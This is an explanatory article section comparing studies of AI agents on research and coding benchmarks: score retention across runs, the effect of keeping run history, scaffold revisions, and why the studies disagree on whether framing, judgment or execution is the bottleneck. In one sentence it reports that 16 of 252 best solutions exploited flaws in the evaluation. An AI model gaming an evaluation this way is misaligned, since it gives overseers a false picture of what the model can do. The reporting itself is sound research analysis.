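| Model | Best score during run | Final score | Share of best score kept | Rounds with a build error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.757 | 0.739 | 98.1% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.687 | 0.682 | 95.8% | 8.9% |
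| GPT-5.5 | 0.680 | 0.663 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.667 | 0.652 | 98.8% | 17.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.573 | 0.587 | 93.2% | 8.5% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.575 | 0.572 | 96.2% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.623 | 0.502 | 80.4% | 14.5% |

DeepSeek found better solutions than Kimi and LongCat but finished last because it often failed to keep them. A scaffold that restored its best version before the run ended could have raised it to about fifth place with the same ideas and code. There is little evidence for Gemini's high feedback control because it averaged only 2.5 tested rounds per run and so had few setbacks to recover from.

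The weak point also depended on the task. GPU programming scored lowest on framing (0.370) and execution (0.850). Model development, the category closest to AI research, scored highest on execution (0.985) and lowest on feedback control (0.743). The low feedback control score may be partly noise, because one model-development task uses a final test of 100 questions, where a few lucky answers can produce a high score that no later version matches.

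### What agents remember from earlier attempts

Li and colleagues also tested how much a run's history helps the next decision. About halfway through a run, they restarted the agent with the same code but without its conversation, notes or code comments, then compared its next saved version with the one from the uninterrupted run. The restart would also remove any implicit plan.

Keeping the history raised the average score of the next version for six of the seven models, by between 0.036 for Opus and 0.145 for LongCat. Kimi's average fell by 0.013, although the history helped on more tasks than it hurt. On a sorting task, GPT-5.5 without its history returned to a method it had already found to be poor. But history could also keep an agent on a poor approach. On a cryptography task, DeepSeek had tried a better algorithm once, found it slow and abandoned it. When restarted without that history,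 the agent implemented the algorithm correctly and overtook the original. The TabPFN agent might have benefited from a similar restart.

Some agents also did better when their scaffold prompted them to reconsider. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 study LongCat's runs on three tasks and then revise LongCat's scaffold. The new version instructed the agent to find out what the verifier rewards and to protect its best result. After every five saved versions, it also prompted the agent to consider whether progress had stalled and a larger change was worth trying. LongCat's average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 with the same scaffold, but neither model clearly benefited on other types of task. The researchers didn't test the instructions separately, so the gain may come from protecting good results as much as from better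 choices.

### Why the studies disagree about the bottleneck

The studies disagree partly because they classify the same mistake differently. Suppose an agent tests reweighting the loss on four cracked parts and then abandons the idea. Kirgis and colleagues would call this poor judgment. By the logic of the hint condition, it is a failure of execution, because the agent had the right idea and still didn't succeed. In Li and colleagues' formulas, it would lower the framing score, because the agent takes longer to reach a good result.

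A fixed metric also leaves an agent with less to decide. An agent that can run a verifier learns within minutes or hours whether its latest version is better, and it can make progress without an original idea. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 classify the best solution for each pairing of model and task, and checked by hand the ones it labeled novel. Only three of 252 solutions were novel approaches, while 111 combined several established techniques and 16 exploited flaws in the evaluation. Agents on the shadow evaluations had no such score, so they had to decide what evidence would answer the question. Their reviewing agent's verdicts gave them little help in finding a better approach. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, from the same project as the shadow evaluations, argues that benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability because they favor precisely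 specified, automatically graded tasks with small budgets and short runs.

Expert grading and automatic scores measure different qualities. ResearchGym gives 0.89 to a method that does worse than the agent's starting code, and a conference reviewer would probably reject a paper about that method. Reviewers also penalize unclear writing and a weak case for the research, neither of which is clearly a fault in choosing an approach or carrying it out.

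The length of the run and the strength of the model matter too. In ResearchGym, GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10, so a broken training program could use up much of a run. Opus 4.8, a newer model, had six days and far more money. That was enough to fix such problems and still reconsider its approach, so its poor choices were easier to see.

This difference affects how much a plan helps, which depends on how well the agent can carry out the recommended approach. On ResearchGym's reinforcement-learning task, GPT-5 scored only 0.02 with the published idea, against an average of 0.14 with its own ideas, so a plan recommending the published idea would have lowered its score. An agent that could implement the idea properly would gain a great deal from the same plan. Better execution can therefore make outside planning more useful, unless the agent also gets better at choosing its own approach.

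Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with more papers and newer models. They could give some agents the human authors' approach and have the same graders judge all the papers without knowing which agents had received it.
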